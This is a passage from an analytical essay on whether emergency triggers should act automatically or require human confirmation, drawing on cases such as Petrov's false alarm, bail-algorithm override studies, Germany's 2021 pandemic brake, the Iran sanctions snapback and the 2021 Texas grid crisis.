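People also misjudge emergencies. During the slump after 2008, Congress let its temporary extension of unemployment benefits lapse five times. Another lapse of only days in December 2020 led about 185,000 Californians to exhaust their benefits early, and they could not claim again until March. Regulators identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, The Independent Panel complained in *Emergency Financing for the Ebola Outbreak* that the money was not clear enough and was not reaching the front line fast enough.

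World Bank officials responded to Covid-19 before the pandemic bonds' conditions had been certified as met. They announced up to $14 billion in help on 3 March 2020 and approved the first projects on 2 April, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020). Like Congress in March, the Bank was responding to an obvious emergency.

Human error does not excuse a badly chosen trigger condition, but it gives us less reason to assume that a human confirmer would have corrected it. The bank thresholds failed because capital did not yet reflect the losses, but regulators often knew about the problems and still acted late. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a watch list, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement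 action until their last 180 days.

### The power to act early

In Malawi, in Congo and at the 25 banks that were never classed as undercapitalised, the trigger did not fire when it should have. Requiring human confirmation would not have helped, because there was nothing to confirm. Someone needed the power to act before the condition was met, and a person can have that power without also being able to block the action once the trigger fires.

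Alongside its bonds, the pandemic fund kept a pot of cash that its steering body could spend more flexibly. It approved $12 million and then $20 million for the Ebola response in Congo, according to Artemis' *World Bank's PEF to pay another $20m for Congo Ebola response*. Insurance Insider ILS's *World Bank's PEF pays out additional $30mn for Ebola crisis* reports a third payment of $30 million. The three payments totaled $62 million, less than half of what the bonds and insurance could have provided. The World Bank now also lets countries redirect money from existing projects without new approvals, according to its *Ebola outbreak response* (2026).

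It is harder to give officials this power over other people's money. Investors would have demanded much higher interest if the World Bank could have taken their money whenever it judged an outbreak serious enough.

Giving officials discretion also doesn't ensure that they will use it. Bank regulators could already downgrade an unsafe bank or demand a plan from it before its capital fell, but GAO had found that they made limited use of their authority to demand plans. GAO proposed adding triggers that would force regulators to act early, even though it had just documented how badly the existing triggers worked.

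A power to act early would not have helped with extended unemployment benefits, which began on time but ended too soon. If the law had continued the payments until an official confirmed that the emergency was over, people still out of work would have kept their benefits even if no official acted. A power to act early doesn't help with false alarms either. Only a power to block or stop the action can prevent mistakes such as a payment to households under the Sahm rule in 2024 or a needless market closure in China.

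## What human confirmation adds and when it is worth the delay

Requiring a person to confirm a trigger is useful only if that person can tell a false alarm from an emergency better than the rule can. The person may know something the rule's drafters left out, but may also make mistakes, and confirming takes time. Whether confirmation is worthwhile therefore depends on how often people are right when they disagree with the rule, and on how much harm the delay does.

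### The broken-leg argument

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits predicts that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he broke his leg this morning. Anyone sensible would ignore the prediction, because the formula takes no account of broken legs, which are too rare to have appeared in its data.

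Meehl did not mean this as a general defence of expert judgment. In his book, he compared experts with formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. Later research supported this finding. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the experts.

The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because it is easy to verify, it almost certainly changes the outcome, and the formula does not include it. A doctor's feeling that a patient is "different from the others" has none of these advantages. In a 1989 review, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that experts who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions.

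Emergency triggers also face cases like Meehl's broken leg, in which a fact outside the rule can change the right decision. The early reports of mostly minor injuries after the Minneapolis tornado are an example. A confirmer is most useful when the drafters did not foresee such a fact, which is probably more common in emergencies than in Meehl's studies because there are fewer past cases to learn from. A formula for predicting how patients will respond to treatment can draw on thousands of earlier patients, whereas the Sahm rule had only nine recessions to draw on. However, the shortage of past cases also means that the confirmer has had just as little practice.

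### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, near Moscow. The computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to judge whether the warning was real, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

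Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. This was weak evidence in the first few minutes, because radar cannot detect missiles that are still below the horizon.

The small number of missiles gave Petrov a reason to doubt the alarm, because it would make little sense to start a nuclear war with only five. The system was designed to detect launches, and five apparent launches were enough to set it off. Petrov could draw on what he knew about how a country would fight such a war, which was not in the satellite data.

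Petrov's decision shows that a human confirmer can catch a dangerous error, but not how often one will. He said afterwards that he had been far from certain. If the missiles had been real, his report of a false alarm would have used up several of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. He also did not control any missiles, so if he had reported an attack, other people would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. He thought that his colleagues, who were career soldiers and not engineers like him, might have passed the alarm on, so the outcome may have depended partly on who was on duty.

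### How often overrides improve on the rule

To find out how often people improve on a rule, researchers need a decision that many people make many times, such as hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers at 131 locations. The firms introduced a computerised job test at different times, so the economists could compare workers hired with and without it. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Workers hired using the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

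Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their workers should have stayed at least as long as other managers' workers. The economists concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. How long people stay is a narrow measure of how good they are at the job, but turnover is expensive for these firms.

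Bail decisions are closer to emergencies, because a mistake can put the public at risk. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. In many places an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime, and the judge may override its recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well judges in one American city made these overrides.

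Such overrides are hard to assess because a defendant in jail can't miss court or reoffend, so a judge who wrongly detains someone never sees the mistake. Cases reach judges almost at random, which means strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The economists therefore used what happened to the people lenient judges released to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released the people they detained.

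"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to dramatic facts about a case.

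So a minority of judges, the 10%, can use helpful information that the algorithm lacks. Each judge decides enough cases to build up a record, so a court could in principle let only those judges override the algorithm. People who confirm emergency triggers rarely have such a record. A health minister might decide once in a career whether to close the schools, and nobody can know beforehand whether that minister is more like the 10% of judges or the other 90%.

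These results may understate what human confirmation adds in emergencies. Algorithms for bail and hiring learn from many similar cases, which leaves people little to add. An emergency rule based on a handful of events will have more gaps for a confirmer to fill.

### Confirmers who approve too readily

Confirmers can also fail by overriding too little. A confirmer with automation bias, the habit of approving whatever a machine recommends, delays the response without changing the decision.

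The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. The judges had therefore learned nothing new about the defendant's risk.

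Albright's results suggest that judges follow recommendations partly to protect themselves. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the algorithm can put some of the blame on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found a similar pattern around elections. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual rate. The rate of missed court dates and new crimes hardly changed, so public scrutiny did not noticeably improve their decisions.

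US immigration authorities have two levels of human review. A risk assessment tool recommends whether to detain or release someone, an officer decides, and a supervisor can overrule the officer. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though these recommendations had become much more common. Supervisors then offset some of that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people.

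This may not strictly be automation bias, because the officers may have agreed with the stricter policy or felt obliged to carry it out. Either way, they changed little of what the tool recommended across thousands of decisions. A rule that requires a human signature can give whoever writes the recommendation almost as much power as a self-executing rule would.

### Germany's emergency brake

In spring 2021 Germany used both kinds of trigger with the same infection threshold, which allows a nearly direct comparison. At first, state governments were required to act when the threshold was reached. Seven weeks later, a federal law applied automatically at the same threshold.

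On 3 March, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to reopen shops, museums and other places in stages. Their resolution, the Bundesregierung's *Videoschaltkonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2021), included an emergency brake. If the seven-day total of new infections in a state or region stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, the rules in force until 7 March would return from the second working day after that.

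The brake was a political agreement, although its text reads like a self-executing trigger. The restrictions were in state law, so each state had to write the brake into its own rules. It therefore failed the do-nothing test, and the state governments were the confirmers.

Some states never adopted the threshold. Under a joint statement of 6 March, *Gemeinsame Erklärung* (2021), Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania would reverse its latest reopenings in a district only if infections there rose above 150. By 22 March cases were growing exponentially, and the chancellor and state leaders resolved that the states must apply the brake consistently. But their resolution, the Bundesregierung's *Videokonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2021), mentioned curfews and tighter limits on meeting people only as examples of further steps states could take.

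The Local reported that some states had still imposed no curfews and were continuing to reopen, while Saarland planned to open leisure and sports venues after Easter to anyone with a negative test. Merkel complained on television that the brake was "not respected everywhere", according to Daily News Hungary's *Angela Merkel incites German states to tighten restrictions due to worsening statistics*. DW's *Merkel vows to take tough action on COVID* reported that she also criticised her ally Armin Laschet, who led the most populous state, and insisted that the agreement allowed no leeway above 100.

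Parliament then passed a federal brake, which took effect on 23 April.

| | March agreement | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 100 on three days in a row | More than 100 on three days in a row |
| Area | State or region | City or district |
| Who had to act | The state government | Nobody |
| Private meetings | One household plus one person | One household plus one person |
| Night curfew | Left to the states | 10pm to 5am, with exceptions |

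The federal restrictions ended once infections had stayed below 100 for five working days in a row, and the law expired on 30 June. Local authorities had to announce when the restrictions would start and end, but they had no say in whether the restrictions applied.

#### Whether the federal brake reduced infections

*Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) compared infections before and after 24 April in all 16 states. During the first weeks of April, the varied state rules slowed the weekly growth in cases by about 50%, or by about 75% where limits on meeting people were stricter. After the federal brake, cases fell at similar rates in every age group and every state except Hamburg, where the trend did not change significantly. Hamburg had imposed a curfew three weeks earlier, so this exception supports the view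 that restrictions reduced infections.

This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, because the law covered all of Germany. In *CODAG Bericht Nr. 16*, a report from the University of Munich, Berger, Gauß and colleagues (2021) found that the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, had started to fall in mid-April, before the law took effect. They concluded that the brake may have helped but was not the only cause. Meanwhile, employers had to offer staff regular tests from 20 April, and more people were getting vaccinated every week, although Schuppert and colleagues found that cases also fell sharply in age groups where few people had been vaccinated.

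Nobody can therefore say how many infections Germany avoided by removing human confirmation. The law also added a curfew, so even a reliable estimate of the law's effect would not isolate the effect of making the trigger automatic. There is much clearer evidence that when infections crossed the threshold, the agreed action often did not follow in March but did follow under the federal law.

The states were less clearly wrong to hold back. Saarland's leaders argued that widespread testing would make reopening safer, which could have been a broken-leg fact, since the threshold did not account for testing. But they were also under pressure from businesses and voters to reopen. An official who confirms a shutdown will get complaints the next morning, while nobody can identify the people who would have fallen ill without it. Bail judges face the opposite pressure before an election, when detention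 is politically safer.

#### The constitutional challenge

Opponents of the federal law argued, among other things, that parliament had wrongly bypassed the authorities that would normally decide on such restrictions. In November 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021). The court described the restrictions as self-executing legislation and ruled that they were compatible with the separation of powers. Officials still interpreted the rules, granted exemptions and enforced them. Parliament also had good reason to think that uneven action by the states had left gaps in protection.

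The court accepted that people have fewer chances to be heard when a statute restricts them directly than when an official decides their case. But the realistic alternative in an epidemic was a general order from a state government, which would hardly have considered individual cases more closely. People could still ask an ordinary court whether the rules applied to them.

The court accepted linking the restrictions automatically to the number of infections, because that number gave the earliest warning and was easy for the public to follow. It judged the threshold by what parliament could reasonably have known in April, so later evidence that the brake did little would not have made it unlawful. But the court said lawmakers cannot rely indefinitely on an uncertain forecast if they could get better information. The law also let the government add exemptions as scientists learned more, and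 on 8 May, about two weeks after the brake took effect, it exempted vaccinated and recovered people from some of the restrictions.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group that opposed the curfew, noted that the court gave parliament wide latitude at almost every step and asked only whether its choices were justifiable. Many choices can meet that standard during a pandemic, so the ruling does not show that the brake was wise.

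### When confirmation is worth the delay

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. It compares each design, from the moment a trigger fires, with an ideal response that acts at once in every real emergency and never in a false alarm.

- **p** is the chance that the emergency is real, given that the trigger has fired.
- **C** is the cost of acting on a false alarm.
- **D** is the harm from waiting for confirmation in a real emergency.
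- **M** is the net harm of never acting in a real emergency.
- **s** is the share of real emergencies that the confirmer approves.
- **t** is the share of false alarms that the confirmer stops.

A self-executing trigger goes wrong only when the alarm is false, so its expected loss is:

**(1 − p)C**

With a confirmer, a real emergency leads to a delay if the confirmer approves the action, and to no action at all if they refuse. A false alarm does harm only if the confirmer fails to stop it. The expected loss is:

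**p[sD + (1 − s)M] + (1 − p)(1 − t)C**

Suppose one alarm in five is real. Acting on a false alarm causes 10 units of harm, while in a real emergency acting late causes 5 and never acting causes 100. The person confirming approves action in 95% of real emergencies and stops it in 90% of false alarms. A trigger that acts by itself causes an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 units of harm per alarm. A trigger that needs confirmation causes 0.2 × (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100) = 1.95 from real emergencies and 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from false alarms, or 2.75 in total, so confirmation is clearly better here.

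The confirmer is better if the false alarms they stop save more than their delays and wrong refusals cost. In symbols, (1 − p)tC must be larger than p[sD + (1 − s)M]. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

**p\* = tC / (tC + sD + (1 − s)M)**

Confirmation has the lower expected loss if p is below this value, and the trigger should act by itself if p is above it. The table shows the effect of changing some of the other numbers while p stays at 0.2, M at 100 and t at 0.9.

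| Case | Self-executing | Confirmation | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10, D = 5, s = 0.95 | 8 | 2.75 | 0.48 |
| Slow confirmer: D = 50 | 8 | 11.3 | 0.15 |
| Reluctant confirmer: s = 0.6 | 8 | 9.4 | 0.17 |
| Costly action: C = 1,000, D = 50 | 800 | 90.5 | 0.94 |

In the first case, confirmation is better unless the harm from delay reaches about 33 or the confirmer approves fewer than about 67% of real emergencies. So a confirmer can be fairly slow or reluctant and still be worth having.

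The last row has the same slow confirmer as the second, but a mistaken action does 100 times as much harm, so confirmation is clearly better. When a mistaken action would be very harmful, waiting can be justified even if the delay itself does serious harm. When a mistaken action would do little harm, acting without confirmation can be justified even if most alarms are false. If C were only 0.1 in the first case, the break-even p would fall to about 0.009, so the trigger should act by itself unless fewer than about one alarm in 100 was real. The 15-minute trading halt fits this case, as long as a halt does some good in a real panic.

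The override studies suggest that 0.95 and 0.9 are optimistic values for s and t. A confirmer who approves everything has s = 1 and t = 0, which gives a loss of 9 in the first case, compared with 8 for the self-executing trigger. The difference is due to the delay. A confirmer who decides by coin toss has s = 0.5 and t = 0.5, which gives a loss of 14.5. Most of the bail judges chose which cases to override about as well as chance would, though they overrode fewer than half of all cases.

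#### Why rare emergencies produce mostly false alarms

The value of p depends on how common the emergency is as well as how good the indicator is. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights, it would give about 100 false alarms for each real attack, so p is only about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Petrov had a good reason for doubt before he looked at how many missiles the system had reported.

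At the other extreme, the Sahm rule's record of nine recessions and two false alarms gives a p of very roughly 9 in 11, or 82%, if signals that came too early count as real. A vote in Congress would then be worth the delay only if the payments it stopped after a false alarm would do at least 4.5 times as much harm as the delays and refusals it caused in a real recession.

#### Confirmation allows a lower threshold

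The choice of confirmer also affects where the threshold should be. In the floodgate example, the 3-metre threshold gave 9 real alarms, 15 false ones and 1 miss, and the 4-metre threshold gave 6, 3 and 4. With the numbers from the first case, and a cost of 100 for each missed flood, the total losses over the 100 days of heavy rain are:

| Threshold | Self-executing | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 250 | About 203 |
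| 4 metres | 430 | About 462 |

At 4 metres most alarms are real, so a confirmer mainly causes delay. At 3 metres there are enough false alarms for a confirmer to be useful, and using one at this threshold gives the lowest loss of the four combinations. The town can use the more sensitive setting because somebody checks the alarms. Comparing the two designs at the same threshold, as in the German case, can therefore underrate confirmation.

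### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only what happens after the alarm sounds, so it leaves out any effect the trigger has beforehand, such as deterring attacks, which is the main effect of a nuclear threat. In the earlier example of an attack on a neighbouring country, retaliating only added to the defender's losses, so M is negative and by this calculation the defender should not retaliate at all. Any case for an automatic response therefore has to rest on the attacks it deters.

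The formula also treats each alarm as if it were the first, although people learn from earlier ones. Traders became used to market-wide halts within two weeks in March 2020, which may have reduced the cost of later ones. A confirmer who has refused ten false alarms in a row may get better at recognising them, or may stop checking properly and refuse a real one, in which case t rises and s falls. Drafters can learn from the confirmer's decisions too, but only if someone records the reasons for refusals. For instance, if the same fact often justified a refusal, they can add it to the trigger's condition.

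Finally, p, s and t can change because people try to influence the outcome. Someone who dislikes a self-executing trigger can tamper with its indicator, as some American banks did by overstating their capital. Investors can make a trading halt more likely by selling before it happens. If a trigger needs confirmation, people can instead lobby the person who confirms it, as nickel traders did when they phoned exchange staff in Hong Kong. An estimate of s based on calm practice runs will therefore be too high if the people harmed by the action can reach the confirmer during the emergency.

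## Designs that combine automatic action with a human decision

People can exercise judgment over a trigger without having to approve its action when it fires. They can vote to stop the action, act before it starts, cancel it in time, keep renewing a permission, or accept a penalty for breaking the rule.

| Design | Example | If nobody acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed default | UN sanctions on Iran | Sanctions return after 30 days | The Security Council, by a vote |
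| Two thresholds | Power cuts in Texas | Relays cut the power | Operators, by cutting enough first |
| Veto window | Red Cross aid before a disaster | Aid goes ahead | Red Cross staff, if a new forecast is better |
| Expiring permission | Dead man's switch on a train | The train stops | The driver, by responding in time |
| Costly override | An independent central bank | The bank's policy stands | The government, at a price |

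### Reversed default: UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six countries and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Russia or China could have blocked their return.

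The drafters got round this by making the Council vote on the opposite question. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, set out the procedure, known as snapback:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
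3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

A veto at the second step therefore restores the sanctions. The idea had a precedent in some UN sanctions committees, which normally need every member's agreement but have occasionally let a decision pass unless every member rejected it.

Britain, France and Germany started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned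 on 27 September.

Reversing the question decided the outcome, even though nobody had to use a veto. If the same countries had taken the same sides on an ordinary proposal to restore sanctions, it would have received nine votes, the minimum needed to pass, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

Snapback is only partly automatic. A state must first complain, and whether a breach is "significant" is a matter of judgment. After a complaint, the sanctions return even if nobody does anything more, so this stage is automatic. Because one willing state is enough, a serious breach is less likely to go unpunished than if all the participants had to agree, but an unjustified complaint is also more likely.

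The 30 days left time to negotiate a deal, and the threat was credible because Iran's supporters could not block it. Britain had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with UN nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and negotiated seriously, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors on 9 September. UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records France as saying that Iran had still not resumed cooperation or revealed where its 450 kg of enriched uranium was. Like the American budget sequester, the trigger fired without producing the deal it was meant to encourage.

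#### The dispute over who could start the clock

The resolution did not appoint anyone to decide whether a complaint was valid. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Sievers and Daws described an argument in early 2020 over whether it still counted as a participant. The United States tried to start the countdown that August, but most of the Council treated its notice as having no effect.

In 2025 Russia argued that the three European countries had lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. Britain replied that Resolution 2231 required only a participant's notification. Russia also held that the matter closed on 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to end. Iran called the sanctions void.

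This dispute has made the sanctions harder to enforce. A committee and a panel of experts used to oversee them. Sievers and Daws noted that the resolution did not explicitly bring either back, though they expected both to return. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), the committee still had no chair in mid-September 2026 and could not work. Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, nine days before it was due to expire.

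Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that France may look for ways to monitor them outside the Council. The drafters had reversed the default only for the sanctions. Appointing a chair or an expert still required agreement, so countries that could not stop the sanctions could block the appointment of people to monitor them.

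### Two thresholds: the Texas power grid

When electricity runs short, grid operators first order power cuts for some customers. If that is not enough, automatic switches called relays disconnect more customers. The relays respond to frequency, which should be 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and falls when customers use more power than generators supply. In Texas, relays must disconnect at least 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, 15% at 58.9 Hz and 25% at 58.5 Hz. They typically act within half a second.

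Early on 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down Texas power stations faster than ERCOT, the grid's operator, could compensate. The figures below come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid.

| Time | Frequency | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12.15am | 59.958 Hz | ERCOT declares an emergency because reserves are low |
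| 1.20am | 59.944 Hz | Operators order the first cuts, of 1,000 megawatts (MW) |
| 1.45am | 59.820 Hz | They order another 1,000 MW |
| 1.50am | 59.496 Hz | They order another 3,000 MW |
| 1.51am | Below 59.4 Hz | A nine-minute clock starts at many power stations |
| 1.54am | 59.304 Hz | Frequency reaches its lowest point |
| 1.55am | 59.306 Hz, then above 59.4 Hz | Operators order another 3,500 MW, and the clock stops |
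| 2.00am | Rising | They order another 2,000 MW |
| 2.02am | Above 60 Hz | Frequency is back to normal |

The main danger was that generators can disconnect to protect themselves if the frequency stays at or below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. It stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for the full nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

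The relays might not have prevented this, because they were set to act at 59.3 Hz, a tenth of a hertz below the level that started the generators' clock. If the frequency had settled at 59.35 Hz, the clock would have run out without the relays acting. The frequency came close enough to 59.3 Hz for a few relays to cut about 276 MW, but almost all the cuts came from the operators, who had ordered 10,500 MW by 2am. A backup trigger needs a threshold that leaves time to avoid the danger. Here, the operators covered the gap between the two automatic systems' thresholds.

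Relays are still necessary, because frequency can fall too fast for anyone to give an order. According to FERC and NERC, operators usually make manual cuts when frequency falls slowly, while relays protect against a rapid fall. The two organizations could not say how far a blackout would have spread if the main relays had acted that night. A sudden large cut might have made the frequency overshoot and disconnected more generators.

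Operators could also use judgment about whom to cut off. Hospitals and police stations were on protected lists, but most of the natural gas facilities the investigators surveyed were not. Some cuts therefore reduced the fuel supply to power stations, although nobody knows by how much.

As the cuts grew to 20,000 MW that evening, power companies ran short of circuits they could switch off. Some had to use circuits reserved for the relays, which weakened the automatic protection by leaving less for the relays to cut if the frequency fell again. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the power cuts.

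Credibility hardly matters on a power grid, because the operators are not trying to influence an opponent.

### Veto window: Red Cross aid before a disaster

The Red Cross sends some aid before a disaster, based on weather forecasts. A national Red Cross or Red Crescent society writes an early action protocol, which sets the forecast threshold that triggers it, what staff will do and how much they can spend. The international federation approves the protocol beforehand. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the federation releases the money without first appealing to donors, so that people can get cash or protect their homes before a storm arrives.

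A protocol can also include a stop mechanism. If a later forecast no longer shows a serious storm, staff cancel the remaining steps. Only the later steps have a veto window, because preparation starts at once.

Suppose a flood plan activates five days before a forecast flood. Staff spend $50,000 on preparations and are due to hand out $150,000 in cash two days later, when a new forecast is available. Out of 100 activations, 60 are followed by floods and 40 are false alarms. If staff use the new forecast to cancel the payments for 20 of the false alarms, they save $3 million. If they also mistakenly cancel two payments that were needed, two communities go without cash before a flood.

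If the person in charge can veto the action instead of having to confirm it, help still arrives when nobody can reach them. In the expected-loss calculation, their absence then only lets false alarms through, whereas a confirmer's absence blocks responses to real emergencies. Accepting more false alarms to avoid missing real emergencies would be terrible for a nuclear launch, but it makes sense for aid, because a poor household can use the cash even if the river stays low.

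How quickly the money goes out depends on how long staff have to veto it. A two-day wait is harmless before a slow river flood forecast five days ahead, but too long before a flash flood. Staff may also stop the money too readily if they fear that donors will complain about waste. The easier it is to stop the money, the less a community can count on it. Allowing a veto only when the forecast changes helps with both problems, but it prevents staff from stopping the money for other good reasons.

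### Expiring permission: the dead man's switch

On many trains the driver must hold down a handle or pedal, known as a dead man's switch. If the driver collapses and lets go, the power shuts off and the brakes come on. Stopping is the default, and the train can keep moving only while someone holds the switch down.

The switch acts within seconds, without anyone having to notice a problem. But it detects only whether a driver is there. An alert driver who is going too fast will keep renewing the permission, so the switch won't prevent a derailment.

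Even the driver's presence can be hard to detect. In January 2003, a train driver had a heart attack at the controls near Waterfall in New South Wales. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the deadman pedal down. The train left the rails on a bend at about 117 km/h, and seven people died. A guard on board could have applied the brakes but did not.

People may also deliberately defeat a switch that they find tiresome to hold down. A Canadian inquiry into a collision near Hinton, Alberta, which killed 23 people in 1986, heard that some drivers put a weight on the pedal. Many railways therefore use a device that requires repeated responses. The German version makes the driver release and press the pedal again at least every 30 seconds. If the driver fails to, a light comes on, then a warning sounds, and then the device applies the brakes. This is harder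 to defeat with a weight, though a drowsy driver may still respond out of habit.

Under the US National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in November 1979 has lasted for decades because every president since has renewed it. Renewing a permission should therefore require fresh evidence that the activity it allows is still justified, because a permission that can be renewed with only a signature may never expire.

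Expiring permission also works only where stopping is safe. A train can usually stop safely, though not in a burning tunnel. A hospital ventilator that switched off whenever a nurse forgot to renew its permission would endanger the patient. The first thing to check about proposals for AI chips with expiring licences is whether the chips can stop safely.

### Costly override: escape clauses and limited discretion

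When a rule has an exception for emergencies, the government is tempted to call any awkward moment an emergency. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government break the rule but penalizing it each time it does.

Lohmann's example was the central bank. A government that wants more jobs before an election may be tempted to allow more inflation. To guard against this, it can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do. That banker will keep inflation low, but may do too little to protect jobs after a severe shock. In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the bank but suffers a fixed penalty for doing so, such as public embarrassment.

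Suppose overruling the bank would itself leave the government 10 units worse off. In an ordinary year, the bank's policy leaves the government 4 units worse off than its own choice would, so the government doesn't overrule it. In an oil crisis the difference would be 25, which would make overruling the bank worthwhile. The bank foresees this and relaxes its policy until the difference is only 10. The power to overrule the bank therefore changes its policy even though the government no longer has a reason to use that power.

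In the model, a moderate penalty for overriding the bank works better than no penalty or a prohibitive one. With no penalty, the government would always get its way, and with a prohibitive one, the bank would never have to adapt. The penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the rule in ordinary times, and the government must not be able to cancel it when it wants to override. Both sides must also be able to see how severe the shock is, because the bank has to know when to give way.

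Canada has had a similar arrangement since 1967. The finance minister can give the central bank a written directive on monetary policy, but it must be specific, apply for a set period and be public. No minister used this power in its first fifty years. This fits the model, but the power would also go unused if issuing a directive had such severe consequences for ministers that none would do so even in a crisis. The budget sequester had the opposite weakness, because Congress could rewrite it whenever the cuts became unpopular enough.

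#### Discretion within a fixed limit

Sometimes the official knows how serious an emergency is but nobody else can check. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, 2006) studies this problem by modelling someone who is tempted to spend too much now but whose real needs vary. Under certain conditions, the best rule sets a minimum amount of saving and lets the person choose any amount above it. For a government, this is equivalent to a spending limit.

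In a simple example, a town is equally likely to need $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50 million for flood repairs. Only the mayor knows the real figure, and he always wants to spend $10 million more than that. Overspending and underspending by the same amount do equal harm.

| Rule | Need 10 | Need 20 | Need 30 | Need 40 | Need 50 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor decides | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
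| Always spend 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Mayor decides, up to 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 |

The spending limit works better than either full freedom or the rigid rule. After smaller floods, the mayor still adjusts spending to the need, although he spends too much. After larger ones, the limit prevents some of the overspending. It leaves the town short of money after the worst floods, but allowing more money only for those would not work, because the mayor could claim that any flood was among the worst.

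This result depends on how biased the official is. If the mayor wanted to overspend by $30 million, the best limit would be $30 million, and he would always spend all of it, just as under a rigid rule. Discretion is therefore worth having only if the official's needs vary enough compared with the temptation to overspend.

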